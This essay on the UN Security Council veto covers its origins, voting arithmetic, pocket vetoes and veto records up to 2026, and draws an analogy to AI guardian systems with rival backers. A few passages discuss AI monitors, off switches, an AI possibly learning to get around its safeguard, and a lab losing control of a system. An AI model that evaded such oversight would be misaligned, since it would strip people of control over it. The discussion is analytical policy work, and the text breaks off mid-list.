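# The UN Security Council veto as a precedent for AI guardians with rival backers

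## The Security Council's veto and the idea of AI guardians

The United Nations Security Council is the part of the UN that deals with war and threats of war. Five of its fifteen member states (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) hold permanent seats, and each can veto almost any decision by voting against it. The permanent members have had this power since the UN began in 1945, and had used it 320 times by the end of 2025, according to *Living with the Veto* (2026), a study by Security Council Report, an organisation that follows the Council's work.

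The veto is relevant to a newer proposal for AI systems that watch over other AI systems and step in when one becomes dangerous. Because states and firms are rivals, there would probably be several such guardians, each with a different sponsor, and each sponsor might want a say in what the others' guardians may do. The Council's five permanent members have worked under a similar rule for eighty years.

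### What the Council does and how it votes

In Article 24 of the United Nations Charter, the organisation's founding treaty, member states give the Council "primary responsibility" for keeping the peace between countries and let it act on their behalf. In Article 25, they agree to accept and carry out its decisions. The General Assembly, where every member state has one vote, may discuss the same crises, but it can only make recommendations on questions of peace and security.

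The Assembly elects the Council's other ten members for two-year terms, and none can serve two terms in a row. They vote but have no veto. Article 23 still lists the Republic of China and the Soviet Union as permanent members, because nobody amended it when the People's Republic of China took over the Chinese seat in 1971 or when Russia took over the Soviet one in 1992.

Two chapters of the Charter contain most of the Council's powers. Under Chapter VI, which covers peaceful settlement, the Council can investigate a dispute, call on the parties to negotiate or accept mediation, and recommend terms, which the parties may refuse. Under Chapter VII, which covers enforcement, states must comply. The Council first determines that there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. It can then order states to cut trade, transport, communications or diplomatic ties with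 the offender, and if it judges these measures inadequate, it can take military action.

Article 27 of the UN Charter sets the Security Council's voting rules. Procedural decisions need any nine of the fifteen votes. All other decisions need nine votes "including the concurring votes of the permanent members", which gives each permanent member a veto, although the Charter never uses that word. A proposal with fourteen votes in favour fails if the one vote against comes from a permanent member. The only exception is that a party to a dispute must abstain from decisions under Chapter VI, a rule known as obligatory abstention. This rule doesn't apply to Chapter VII, so a permanent member that invades its neighbour can veto sanctions against itself.

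### Why five states got a veto

The drafters of the UN Charter narrowed the veto they inherited from the League of Nations, the UN's predecessor between the world wars. A League decision generally required the agreement of every member represented at the meeting. James (2024), in *The San Francisco Conference and the Evitable UN Vetoes*, counts up to fifteen vetoes in the League's Council and 58 in its Assembly. After Japan invaded Manchuria in 1931, China asked the League for collective action. Japan vetoed a resolution condemning the invasion and then left the League.

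The League's other great weakness was the absence of the United States, even though President Woodrow Wilson had proposed the organization. Every member had a veto, but this did not reassure the US Senate because Article X of the League's Covenant committed members to preserve one another's territory and independence against outside aggression. As James explains, that obligation seemed to bind a state before any vote, so a vote in the League's Council offered no way out of it. Senators feared having to defend other countries' colonies and disputed borders, and the treaty fell short of the two-thirds majority it needed. The UN's planners wanted fewer vetoes and the United States as a member.

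The leaders of all four powers then planning the organisation (the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and China) wanted a veto in nearly all cases. The documents that James assembles do not support the popular account that Stalin forced it on reluctant Americans. A US plan of December 1943 already included unanimity among the permanent members as one of two options for decisions on disputes and the use of force. The four powers disagreed about whether a great power should be able to vote on a dispute in which it was involved. The Americans, British and Chinese thought at first that it should not. The Soviet Union insisted that it should, because it expected to have no friends on the Council, and Stalin had not forgotten that the League of Nations had expelled his country over its war with Finland. By January 1945 President Roosevelt was also having doubts about barring a party to a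 dispute from voting. He worried aloud that a quarrel between the United States and Mexico might come before the Council and the United States would have no vote.

Roosevelt, Churchill and Stalin settled the point at Yalta, in Crimea, in February 1945. Their agreement, known as the Yalta formula, was written into law as the proviso in Article 27. A party to a dispute would abstain when the Council was seeking a peaceful settlement but would keep its vote, and any veto, when the Council was considering enforcement.

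States that had not been promised a veto objected to it at San Francisco, where some fifty delegations met from April to June 1945 to finish the Charter. They argued that the veto contradicted the Charter's own principle of the sovereign equality of states. Some added that a fixed list of permanent members would leave the UN unable to adapt as power shifted, a criticism that has held up. The most persistent critic was the Australian delegate Herbert Evatt, whose proposals included requiring three vetoes to defeat a motion. He could accept a veto over a "shooting-match", since the big powers would do the shooting, but not "a veto on a talking match".

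It was unclear how far the veto applied to discussion. *Forde and Evatt to Chifley* (1945), a cable from the Australian delegation to its government, reported that New Zealand had called the Yalta formula far from clear and had asked the sponsoring governments exactly which decisions the veto affected. Only the British replied, with a personal opinion that it did not block an inquiry into a dispute. The next day Forde and Evatt cabled that the Soviet ambassador had told the other powers that, in Moscow's view, the veto applied even to discussing a dispute. The Soviet position nearly ended the conference. US President Harry Truman's envoy Harry Hopkins, who was already in Moscow, raised the matter with Stalin on 6 June. Stalin called it insignificant and gave way immediately.

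Two days later the four sponsoring governments issued a joint statement on voting, which France later supported. The four argued that the permanent members would carry the main burden of keeping the peace, so nobody could expect them "to assume the obligation to act in so serious a matter" because of a decision they had not agreed to. By his own account, the US senator Tom Connally told the delegates that they could go home and report that they had defeated the veto, but that they could also report "We tore up the Charter!", and he then ripped up his copy of the draft in front of them. The committee approved the voting rule by 30 votes to 2, with 15 abstentions.

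Two arguments had secured the veto. The first was that the strongest states would not join without it, and the League of Nations had been weak without the United States. The second was that the Charter's drafters expected members to provide armed forces when the Council called for them, and no great power would let a majority of other states send its soldiers to war.

The argument about troops is sound, but it justifies a veto only over enforcement. It does not justify a veto over investigations or recommendations, which commit nobody's army, and this was Evatt's complaint. To defend that wider veto, the great powers had only the argument from membership, which amounted to a threat to leave. In May 1945 the Otago Daily Times' *San Francisco Talks* (1945) reported that at least two great-power delegations were saying Russia would not ratify the Charter if the small nations amended the veto.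 Nobody tested whether this was a bluff. Stalin's retreat over discussion suggests that some of what the powers presented as essential was negotiable. On the other hand, Truman later wrote that the Senate would not have passed any arrangement without a veto, and with the memory of 1919 still fresh, there is little reason to doubt him.

The number of vetoes was less settled than whether there would be any. France at first signalled that it would not take a permanent seat, and changed its mind partly to protect its colonial interests. Roosevelt for a time wanted Brazil as a sixth permanent member. James concludes that the UN could not have existed without at least three vetoes, for the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain. Those three could have wrecked the project by withdrawing. France and China got their vetoes largely because one of the three wanted an ally or a counterweight on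 the Council.

### Why the veto is so hard to remove

In his closing speech at San Francisco, Truman told the delegates that the Charter had not been "poured into a fixed mold" and that later generations would improve it. This was fair for most of the text but not for the veto, because Article 108 lets any permanent member block an amendment. An amendment needs the votes of two thirds of the General Assembly's members, and then ratification by two thirds of the UN's member states, "including all the permanent members of the Security Council". With 193 member states, two thirds is 129, but even 192 ratifications would not be enough if France's were missing. A permanent member must cast a negative vote to block a proposal in the Council, whereas an amendment fails if that member's parliament never gets round to ratifying it.

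A review conference under Article 109 does not avoid this requirement. Two thirds of the General Assembly and any nine members of the Security Council can call one, and no permanent member can veto that decision, but any change the conference recommends still needs the same ratifications from all five permanent members.

A Charter amendment that came into force in 1965 enlarged the Council from eleven members to fifteen and raised the number of votes needed from seven to nine, but it left the five vetoes unchanged. Security Council Report, which is critical of how the permanent members use the veto, expects it to survive in its present form for the foreseeable future and focuses on ways to restrain its use. Under Article 108, nobody can revise the terms on which the great powers agreed to join in 1945 without those powers' consent.

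### AI guardians

Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist who then headed the Allen Institute for AI, and Amitai Etzioni, a sociologist at George Washington University, made an early case in two short articles for using AI systems to police other AI systems. Their *To Keep AI Safe — Use AI* (2016) describes a hypothetical bank that uses a learning program to sort loan applications. The bank has told the designers to ignore race and anything that stands in for it, such as postal codes, but the program still turns down Black applicants whose credit scores are as good as those of white applicants it accepts. Nobody intended this result. The program worked out its own rules from the data, and it keeps changing them as new data arrive, faster than any human inspector can follow. The Etzionis propose a second layer of AI to monitor and question such programs and, in extreme cases, shut them down.

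Etzioni and Etzioni's second article, *Designing AI Systems that Obey Our Laws and Values* (2016), calls these overseers "AI Guardians" and explains why human supervisors need them. AI systems keep learning after their release and may drift from their instructions. Their workings are often opaque, sometimes even to their programmers, and they make many choices without asking anyone. The Etzionis argue that a guardian need not be smarter than the system it oversees, as long as that system cannot outwit it. They compare it to a household circuit breaker, which is much simpler than the wiring it protects. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because an AI system, unlike wiring, might learn to get around its safeguard.

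In the earlier essay, the Etzionis admit that nobody seems to have a satisfactory answer to the question of who guards the guardians, and they offer two partial ones. One is to divide power among many guardians, built by different parties, so that they check one another and none becomes all-powerful. This idea is modeled on constitutional government and on competitive markets, which laws against collusion keep competitive. A single guardian strong enough to stop any dangerous system would be strong enough to dominate everyone, either because it malfunctioned or because it served whoever controlled it. With several guardians, the failure or capture of one need not be fatal.

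The other partial answer is human control. Every guardian should have an off switch, and the second article gives final authority over it to the people who build and use the technology. That is reasonable enough for a bank's loan software.

The stakes are higher if an AI guardian's task is to protect collective human control, meaning the ability of people in general, not just one company or ruler, to direct and correct powerful AI systems. A guardian in this stronger sense has to detect and stop threats to that control even against the wishes of those who run it, because the threats may come from them. A state or firm, its backer, still has to build it and pay for its computers, and can probably switch it off. The Etzionis meant the off switch as a last safeguard, but it also lets backers stop their own guardians from acting against them.

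Nobody has negotiated the terms on which guardians whose backers distrust each other would act together, so we can only infer what the backers would demand, but the 1945 arguments for the veto apply fairly well. A state will hesitate to join any scheme that lets a rival's guardian shut down its data centres, since it cannot easily tell an honest alarm from sabotage. It will also be unwilling to let a majority of rivals send its own guardian into a fight it wants no part in. A right to block joint action addresses both worries. The backers running the most powerful systems would be in the best position to insist on this right, because the scheme would be pointless without them.

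Suppose three states each back an AI guardian, and a laboratory in one of them loses control of an AI system. The other two guardians detect this and propose cutting the system off from its networks. The laboratory's government objects, because it thinks the danger is exaggerated or fears losing its lead. If each backer has a veto, the system keeps running. But if the other two had raised a false alarm to cripple a competitor, the same veto would have prevented an abuse. The veto blocks action in both cases, and in both, the people of a fourth country with no guardian have no say, even though they may be the ones the system harms.

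## How one negative vote blocks a decision

A Security Council vote comes after days or weeks of negotiation. The veto decides some votes outright, but it also affects what members write, cut and give up on before the vote.

### From first draft to vote

Any Council member can propose a resolution, but on most long-running subjects one member, the "penholder", does the drafting. The United States is the penholder on Abyei, a border territory claimed by both Sudan and South Sudan. Security Council Report's *UN Interim Security Force for Abyei* (2025) describes a routine renewal of the peacekeeping mission there. The US circulated a first draft on 3 November 2025 and held one round of negotiations two days later. On 10 November it circulated a revised text "under silence", meaning that members accepted it unless they objected by the next afternoon. China and Russia objected. The vote was still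 scheduled for 14 November, and by then the text was "in blue", the final form for a vote.

Breaking silence, which means objecting to a draft resolution before a set deadline, does not by itself block the draft. The penholder, the member leading the drafting, can revise the text or put it to a vote unchanged in the hope that the objectors will abstain. Elected members can also break silence, but a draft can usually pass without the vote of any one of them.

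A member that fails to change the text in negotiation can still propose an amendment at the meeting. The Council votes on amendments before the whole draft. In October 2024, for example, it voted first on two Algerian amendments concerning the UN mission in Western Sahara, according to Security Council Report's *Western Sahara* (2024). Amendments count as substantive matters, so a permanent member can veto them. In 2025, Russia vetoed two amendments to a draft on Ukraine.

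### Nine votes, and what an abstention does

The permanent members cannot pass anything by themselves, because they need at least four elected members to reach the nine-vote threshold. Any seven members can defeat a draft by abstaining, since that leaves only eight to support it.

An elected member's abstention has the same effect as a vote against, because neither counts toward the nine votes a draft needs to pass. A permanent member's abstention does not count toward the nine either, but unlike a vote against, it does not block the draft. In theory, nine elected members could pass a resolution even if all five permanent members abstained.

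A permanent member can abstain without blocking a decision, although the Charter's phrase "concurring votes" seems to require all five to vote in favour. Felsenthal and Machover (2014), in *Voting Power in the UN Security Council*, trace how practice moved away from the text. Since 1946 the Council has not treated a permanent member's declared abstention as a veto. In 1947 it extended this rule to permanent members who took no part in a vote, and in 1950 to those who were absent. The 1950 change had large consequences because the Soviet Union was boycotting the Council that June, when the other members called on states to help defend South Korea.

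The International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, accepted in its 1971 Namibia opinion that a permanent member can voluntarily abstain without blocking a resolution. The Council had asked about the legal consequences of South Africa's continued presence in Namibia. South Africa argued that the request was invalid because two permanent members, the Soviet Union and Britain, had abstained on it. The Court rejected this argument because the Council, including its permanent members, had consistently treated voluntary abstention as no obstacle to a resolution, and the UN's members had generally accepted the practice. To block a resolution, a permanent member had only to vote against it. UN members have not amended the Charter's wording to match.

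In practice, an abstention does not count as a veto, so a permanent member can object to a resolution without being responsible for its failure. In October 2025 the United States proposed renewing the Western Sahara mission in a resolution that favoured Morocco's plan for the territory. EFE's *Rusia no vetó resolución sobre Sáhara* (2025) reports that Russia's ambassador, Vasily Nebenzia, accused the Americans of using the Council to advance their national position, but said Russia had chosen not to block the renewal in order to give the peace process another chance. The resolution passed with eleven votes in favour and none against, while Russia, China and Pakistan abstained (UN, 2025). Under a literal reading of the Charter, Russia would have had to either vote for a text it disliked or block the mission's renewal.

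### Procedural votes and the double veto

No member can veto a procedural decision, such as what to put on the agenda or whom to invite to speak. On 31 January 2022, less than a month before Russia invaded Ukraine, Russia and China voted against holding a public meeting on the Russian troops massing at the border. Ten members voted for it, and the meeting went ahead.

The Charter does not define "procedural", however. In their joint statement at San Francisco, the four sponsoring powers gave examples and added that if members disagreed about whether a proposal was procedural, settling the question would require a vote subject to the veto. A permanent member could therefore use a "double veto", first to block the claim that a proposal was procedural and then to block the proposal itself. Evatt had feared something like this at San Francisco. The Soviet Union used the double veto in May 1948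 to stop a Chilean proposal for a subcommittee that would have heard evidence about the Communist coup in Czechoslovakia.

The Council's president can defeat a double veto by ruling that a proposal is procedural. The ruling stands unless enough members vote to overturn it, and the presidency passes to a different member each month. In 1950 the Republic of China, which then held the Chinese seat, tried a double veto to keep the People's Republic out of a debate about Taiwan. The British president, Gladwyn Jebb, ruled the invitation procedural, and the Council let his ruling stand. In 1959 the Italian president made a similar ruling against the Soviet Union, and the Council set up a subcommittee on Laos by ten votes to one. Permanent members have rarely tried the double veto since. Their control over proceedings depends partly on who is president and how many other members will support that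 person.

### When a vote against is not a veto

A permanent member's negative vote is a veto only if the draft would otherwise have passed. On 11 March 2026 the Council voted on two drafts about the war that had begun on 28 February with American and Israeli strikes on Iran. It adopted Bahrain's draft, which condemned Iran's attacks on its neighbours, and rejected Russia's. Security Council Report (2026) lists four votes for the Russian draft (China, Russia, Pakistan and Somalia), two against (the United States and Latvia) and nine abstentions. The draft needed nine votes, so it would have failed even if the United States had voted for it. The American vote was therefore not a veto, although Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, reported it as one.

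The same mistake appeared in October, when The Standard's *Russia, US veto rival UN Western Sahara resolutions* (2026) described the defeats of two rival drafts as vetoes, although only the Russian vote was one. Xinhua's *Security Council fails to renew mandate of UN mission for Western Sahara* (2026) reported that the Council voted on both drafts on the 30th. The American draft, which would have made large changes to the UN mission, won eleven votes, but Russia vetoed it. The Russian draft, a plain one-year renewal, got three votes for and one against, from the United States, with eleven abstentions. The mission was left without a new mandate.

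The distinction between a veto and a shortage of votes affects the historical tally of vetoes. It also affects what happens next, since a veto has normally led to a debate in the General Assembly since 2022 and a shortage of votes does not. However, the distinction can hide a veto's influence. Some of the eleven abstainers may have found the Russian draft acceptable but seen no point in backing a text the United States would block. If so, the American veto influenced the outcome without being used.

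### The arithmetic of the voting rule

If all fifteen members vote either yes or no, there are 2¹⁵, or 32,768, possible combinations of votes. A draft passes only when the five permanent members and at least four of the ten elected members vote yes. There are 210 ways to choose exactly four elected members out of ten, 252 ways to choose five, and so on up to one way to choose all ten:

210 + 252 + 210 + 120 + 45 + 10 + 1 = 848

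Of the 32,768 possible combinations of yes and no votes among the Council's 15 members, 848, or 2.6%, pass a decision. If any nine yes votes were enough, 9,949 combinations, or about 30%, would pass. The veto blocks more than nine tenths of those 9,949.

Felsenthal and Machover show that this yes-or-no rule is equivalent to a weighted vote in which each permanent member has seven votes, each elected member has one, and a decision needs 39. The five permanent members and four elected ones reach exactly 39, but if one permanent member votes no, the other fourteen members together reach only 38.

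The seven-to-one ratio understates the gap in influence between permanent and elected members. The Shapley-Shubik index, which Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik introduced in 1954, measures how often each member casts the deciding vote. If members join a coalition one at a time, a member's index is the share of all possible orders in which its vote gives the coalition enough to pass the draft. An elected member can do this only by joining ninth, after all five permanent members and three other elected members. That happens in about 0.19% of orders. By this measure, each permanent member has about 19.6% of the power, and the ten elected members together have less than 2%.

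A permanent member has about 105 times the voting power of an elected member. Before the Council grew in 1965, the ratio was about 91 to 1, according to *Is it me, or is "Veto" starting to sound really good* on the mathematics site Gonit Sora. The enlargement slightly raised the elected members' combined share of power but divided it among ten states instead of six, so each had less.

All these figures assume that permanent members cannot abstain. Felsenthal and Machover redo the count so that permanent members can vote yes, vote no or abstain, each with equal probability. Elected members still have only two choices, because their abstentions have the same effect as votes against. Felsenthal and Machover measure power with the Banzhaf index, which counts the combinations of votes in which a member could change the result by changing its own vote, then converts these counts into shares.

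| | Yes or no only | Permanent members may abstain |
|---|---|---|
| Possible combinations | 32,768 | 248,832 |
| Combinations that pass | 848 (2.6%) | 9,949 (4.0%) |
| Banzhaf share of each permanent member | 16.7% | 10.4% |
| Banzhaf share of each elected member | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Passing combinations that a given elected member could defeat | 9.9% | 30.2% |

Ignoring abstention makes the Council look more prone to deadlock than it is under its rules, and makes elected members look weaker. When some permanent members abstain, a draft needs more than four elected votes, and each of those votes becomes harder to replace. Counting abstention reduces a permanent member's advantage over an elected member, by the Banzhaf measure, from about ten to one to about two to one. Part of that drop comes from the method, which tests whether a permanent member could change the result by lowering its support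 one step, from yes to abstention or from abstention to no. Whether or not abstention is counted, a permanent member can defeat every draft that would otherwise pass.

These percentages are useful for showing the effect of the voting rule alone, before anyone's interests come into play. They don't predict how often drafts pass, because they assume that each member chooses at random between two or three equally likely votes. In practice, sponsors negotiate first and often withdraw a draft they expect to lose. In 2024 the Council adopted 46 resolutions, while vetoes stopped seven drafts, the most since 1986.

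### The pocket veto

A permanent member can often get its way without voting. If it lets the others know that it will vote no, the sponsors may drop their draft or cut the parts it objects to, which is known as a pocket veto. Sometimes the threat is explicit, but a private remark may be enough, as may an objection under the silence procedure, in which a draft counts as agreed unless a member objects by a deadline. Sponsors who already know a permanent member's views may never write the draft.

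Such threats occasionally surface in public. According to the UN summary of a Council meeting in October 2025, Russia's representative spoke of "the threat of the veto" in connection with the mandate of a UN verification mission. China's representative complained that an unnamed country treated UN missions like dishes at an "all-you-can-eat buffet".

Nobody has a reliable count of pocket vetoes, because the negotiations are private and the participants have reasons to misreport them. A sponsor may blame a threatened veto for the failure of a draft that would never have won nine votes, while the permanent member may deny having threatened anything. Even with honest accounts, a count would require knowing what the Council would have adopted without the threat. Security Council Report includes better documentation of pocket vetoes among its options for curbing the veto's harmful effects. This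 would help with explicit threats but could hardly capture the drafts that sponsors never wrote.

This gap in the record also makes the count of open vetoes harder to interpret. In *The Procedure of the UN Security Council* (2025), Sievers and Daws write that divisive votes have become much more common since 2000, and especially since 2010. They attribute this partly to members being less willing to hide the Council's divisions. A sponsor that once would have withdrawn a doomed draft may now insist on a vote to make a rival veto it in public. Some of the rise in vetoes could therefore come from drafts that a threatened veto, or pocket veto, would once have kept from a vote. A decade with few open vetoes could be one in which such threats worked.

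### Bargaining with a power that can act alone

Winter's *Voting and vetoing* (1996) presents a mathematical model of a committee that bargains over a benefit, in which some members hold a veto. In equilibrium, when no member can do better by changing its strategy alone, the members without a veto get nothing. This is because every deal needs every veto holder, while the other members are interchangeable and can be played off against one another. The paper also examines two ways to reduce the veto holders' advantage, a deadline for the negotiations and a larger committee with more members who lack a veto. In practice, the Security Council's elected members do get something, partly because they want different things from a resolution and often settle for changes of wording that matter little to the permanent members.

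Voeten (2001), in *Outside Options and the Logic of Security Council Action*, finds that when one veto holder is a superpower that can act without the Council, alone or with an ally, this "outside option" lets it obtain agreements that the others would otherwise veto.

In a hypothetical crisis, the possible responses range from 0, where nothing happens, to 10, a full military intervention. A superpower wants 8, a rival with a veto wants 2, and each prefers outcomes closer to its own goal. If the superpower can't act alone, a veto leaves the outcome at 0. The rival will then accept any resolution up to 4, because 4 is as far from its goal as 0 is.

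Now suppose the superpower can carry out its preferred response alone, but the money, risk and lost legitimacy involved would be as bad for it as moving 3 points away from that response. A veto now leads to 8 instead of 0, so the rival is better off with any resolution below 8. The superpower is better off with anything above 5, because it then gives up less than 3 points. The two can agree on something between 5 and 8, which is much closer to what the superpower wants than the 4 it could get before. Voeten finds that the superpower still generally has to accept less than its ideal in these agreements.

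The rival may not know how great a burden acting alone would be for the superpower. It may mistake a serious threat for a bluff and veto a resolution at 6. The superpower then acts alone, and both end up worse off than they would have been at 6. The rival can also mistake a bluff for a serious threat. If the burden of acting alone is 9 points, the superpower would rather do nothing, but a rival that believes the threat may still agree to 6. The Council then authorises an intervention that the superpower would never have begun alone. Voeten uses this reasoning to explain Council decisions in the 1990s, including the failure to agree on intervention in Kosovo.

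The model explains why a state with a veto sometimes accepts a resolution it dislikes, which a count of votes can't. It works best when the resolution would restrain the superpower. If the superpower intends to act the same way regardless, the rival gains little by agreeing to a resolution.

### The Strait of Hormuz draft

During the negotiations over the Strait of Hormuz in March and April 2026, the threat of a veto changed a draft before the veto was cast. Around a fifth of the oil the world consumes passes through the strait. After the American and Israeli strikes of 28 February, Iran attacked commercial ships there and reportedly laid mines, but let through some vessels it considered "non-hostile". Bahrain, an elected member of the Council, drafted a response with Jordan and the other Gulf states.

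Security Council Report's *Middle East Crisis* (2026) traces the draft through six revisions, often tentatively because most of the talks were private. Bahrain's first version, of 21 March, invoked Chapter VII and would have authorised states to use "all necessary means", the Council's usual phrase for military force, to keep the strait open. The authorisation covered the waters in and around the strait and had no end date. This version also declared the Council ready to impose sanctions on anyone who interfered with shipping.

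China and Russia objected to the whole approach, arguing that the text would legitimise force without clear limits and ignored the causes of the war. They urged Bahrain to drop the text and twice objected to it under the silence procedure. In the third revision, Bahrain removed the reference to Chapter VII but kept both the authorisation to use force and a finding that Iran's actions threatened international peace and security. China and Russia replied that this changed little. They had a point, because an authorisation to use force has much the same effect whether or not the text cites Chapter VII.

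Other members wanted limits on the plan. Britain and Colombia softened the passage on sanctions. The three African members asked that any action have due regard for the safety of shipping. The fourth revision confined the authorisation to the strait and its adjacent waters and set it to last at least six months. France, supported by Greece, wanted force to be strictly defensive and also broke silence. Bahrain accepted the French wording, "all defensive means necessary". It put a text in blue on 2 April for a vote the next day, but postponed the vote as the disagreements continued.

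The version put to the vote on 7 April did not authorise any action. AFP (2026) reported that the text had been diluted to remove the permission to use force that the Gulf states had wanted. The draft "strongly encouraged" coordinated defensive efforts, including escorts for merchant ships, by states that used the strait. It still demanded that Iran stop its attacks, and it kept the finding of a threat to peace. Eleven members voted in favour, Colombia and Pakistan abstained, and China and Russia voted against. This time the negative votes decided the outcome, and the UN (2026) recorded that the draft failed "due to a negative vote of a permanent member".

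The official record therefore shows vetoes of a fairly mild text. The bigger change, from permission to use force to encouragement of escorts, happened in the preceding two weeks and does not appear in any veto count. The threat of a Chinese or Russian veto does not account for all of it, because France, Greece and Britain wanted narrower wording for their own reasons. Nobody knows whether the first draft could have won nine votes. Even in this unusually well-documented case, it is hard to say how much of the dilution was a pocket veto.

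The result also fits Voeten's model only loosely. The United States was already fighting Iran without the Council's permission, so it could act alone. President Donald Trump was also calling for a multinational naval coalition, but several allies were cautious, and some ruled out taking part in enforcement. China and Russia may have doubted that a veto would lead to anything worse than the war already under way. They may also have vetoed the draft for the reasons they gave, which were that it could be read as approving military action and that it left out the part the United States and Israel had played in starting the war. The draft merely reaffirmed states' existing right to defend their own ships from attack, so the vetoes withheld the Council's approval without making the escorts illegal.

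## What has been vetoed, and for whose benefit

The two votes against the Hormuz draft on 7 April were the first vetoes of 2026. On 17 September China and Russia vetoed an American draft that would have kept a panel of experts monitoring sanctions on Iran for another year, and on 30 October Russia vetoed the American draft on Western Sahara. Vetoes have blocked 267 proposals since 1946. Permanent members cast 325 individual vetoes against those proposals, and the official record lists the country behind all but two of those votes.

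### The count by country and decade

Sievers and Daws list every veto in *Vetoes of draft resolutions and proposed amendments* (2025), published on SCProcedure, the website that updates their handbook. The table groups their entries by decade and adds the five votes of 2026. The national columns leave out the two unattributed vetoes, but the last column includes the proposals they blocked.

| Period | Soviet Union / Russia | United States | United Kingdom | France | China | Proposals blocked |
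|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1946–49 | 43 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 44 |
| 1950–59 | 42 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 46 |
| 1960–69 | 18 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 19 |
| 1970–79 | 7 | 21 | 12 | 7 | 2 | 34 |
| 1980–89 | 4 | 46 | 15 | 7 | 0 | 50 |
| 1990–99 | 2 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 10 |
| 2000–09 | 4 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 14 |
| 2010–19 | 19 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 22 |
| 2020 to October 2026 | 19 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 28 |
| Total | 158 | 94 | 30 | 18 | 23 | 267 |

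Published veto totals differ, and sometimes match only by accident. Security Council Report's figure of 320 for the end of 2025 includes two vetoes cast in private meetings on the choice of a Secretary-General, in 1953 and 1996. The Soviet Union later acknowledged the first and the United States the second, but only unofficially. SCProcedure's *Overview of vetoes cast from 1946 to present* (2026) also gives 320, but leaves out those two and includes the two on Hormuz.

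The UN library's list is shorter. It omits sixteen proposals on new members vetoed on 13 December 1955 and three amendments that Russia and the United States vetoed in 2023 and 2025. Vetoes of single paragraphs also complicate the count. In June 1946 the Soviet Union vetoed three paragraphs of a draft on Franco's Spain and then the whole draft, which SCProcedure counts as one veto. Joint vetoes raise the total. On 30 April 1981 France, Britain and the United States vetoed four drafts on Namibia, which makes twelve vetoes but only four blocked proposals.

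### From membership applications to Israel

The Soviet Union cast 85 of the 92 attributed vetoes before 1960, and 49 of those 85 were about admitting new members to the UN. It rejected Italy six times. Most of the applicants were friendly to the West, and each would have added a vote to a General Assembly in which the Soviet Union was already heavily outnumbered. (Security Council Report puts Soviet vetoes on membership at 37 for the whole Cold War, but SCProcedure's vote-by-vote list supports its own figure of 51.)

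Moscow also blocked applicants it had no particular quarrel with, such as Nepal and Ireland, to bargain for the admission of its allies. On 13 December 1955 the Republic of China vetoed Mongolia, a Soviet ally, and the Soviet Union responded by vetoing thirteen other countries. Sixteen states, including Italy and several Soviet allies, joined the next day under a compromise that left out Mongolia and Japan.

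The United States cast its first veto on 17 March 1970, when it joined Britain in blocking a draft on Southern Rhodesia, the British colony whose white minority government had declared independence. Since that day it has cast 94 vetoes, compared with 55 by the Soviet Union and Russia. Security Council Report follows the legal scholar Michael Scharf in linking the reversal to decolonisation, which ended the pro-Western majority in the General Assembly, the body that elects the Council's non-permanent members. While most of those members sided with Washington, a draft it disliked would usually fall short of the required votes without an American veto, so the absence of such vetoes before 1970 is poor evidence of restraint.

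More than half of the American vetoes have concerned Israel, including its occupation of Palestinian territory and its military operations in Lebanon. The United States has also used the veto to protect itself, casting seven vetoes on complaints by Nicaragua, where it was backing an armed rebellion, and others over its invasions of Grenada and Panama. The Soviet Union vetoed resolutions on its invasions of Hungary, Czechoslovakia and Afghanistan, and Britain and France vetoed resolutions on their attack on Egypt in 1956. China is the only permanent member that has not used the veto to shield its own military operations.

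Britain and France cast their last vetoes on 23 December 1989, when they joined the United States in blocking criticism of its invasion of Panama. Many of their earlier vetoes concerned southern Africa. Britain vetoed seven drafts on Southern Rhodesia, and between 1974 and 1981 the three Western powers jointly vetoed ten on South Africa and Namibia. They had strong economic ties with South Africa and argued that punishing it would be counterproductive. Those disputes ended when Zimbabwe and Namibia became independent and apartheid fell.

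France now presents not using its veto as a policy. According to Le Site Info's *Sahara marocain* (2026), its ambassador told the General Assembly after Russia's October veto that using the veto requires restraint and discernment. France may not have needed much restraint, because both it and Britain can abstain, or even vote in favour, when they expect an American veto. Britain cast 23 of its 30 vetoes alongside the United States, and France 13 of its 18.

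Permanent members vetoed ten proposals in the 1990s, the fewest of any decade. American power was at its height, and Russia was weak and comparatively cooperative. Moscow cast no vetoes between February 1984 and May 1993. China's two vetoes in the 1990s blocked UN missions in Guatemala and Macedonia, both of which had diplomatic relations with Taiwan. Like the Soviet vetoes on membership, these suggest that a veto may hurt a state that has little to do with the dispute behind it.

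From 1990 to 2014, vetoes blocked 30 proposals. In the next ten years they blocked 37, or three times as many per year, and 14 of those were on Syria. The recent rate is still below that of the 1980s, when vetoes blocked five proposals a year, so the rise is steep mainly because vetoes were rare in the years after the Cold War. China's vetoes have also become more frequent, but since 2007 it has cast every one together with Russia, and it often abstains when Russia vetoes alone.

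### Syria, Gaza and Ukraine

Russia has vetoed 18 draft resolutions on Syria since the civil war began in 2011, ten of them with China. Six dealt with chemical weapons and five with bringing aid across the border. The other seven included calls for ceasefires, condemnations of the government and an attempt in 2014 to refer the war to the International Criminal Court. Each draft received between nine and thirteen votes in favour.

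Bashar al-Assad's government was an old Russian ally and hosted a Russian naval base. Russia and China said Western states might use a resolution to help overthrow Assad, as they believed had happened in Libya. That objection is more plausible for the early drafts than for later ones on aid deliveries. Russia entered the war on Assad's side in September 2015, and 14 of its 18 vetoes came after that. A draft against bombing Aleppo, for example, would have restricted Russian aircraft as well as Syrian ones.

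Between October 2023 and September 2025, the United States vetoed six draft resolutions and one amendment on the war in Gaza. Most of the drafts demanded a ceasefire. Among other objections, American diplomats said that drafts failed to condemn Hamas or to recognise Israel's right to defend itself, and that a ceasefire without the release of hostages would help Hamas. Support for the drafts grew from twelve votes for the first to fourteen for each of the last three. Britain abstained on the first three and voted for the others, while France voted for all six.

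Two more vetoes on Gaza are harder to classify, because China and Russia were not protecting an ally in the way the United States was protecting Israel. In October 2023 and March 2024 they blocked American drafts, which they criticised for failing to demand a ceasefire clearly enough. Both had an interest in embarrassing Washington, but Algeria, which had proposed its own ceasefire resolution, also voted against the March draft. Three days after that vote, the United States abstained and the Council adopted resolution 2728, which demanded a ceasefire for Ramadan, but the fighting continued.

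On Ukraine, Russia has vetoed four drafts and two amendments, each time alone:

- in March 2014, a draft rejecting the referendum in Crimea that Russia used to justify annexing it;
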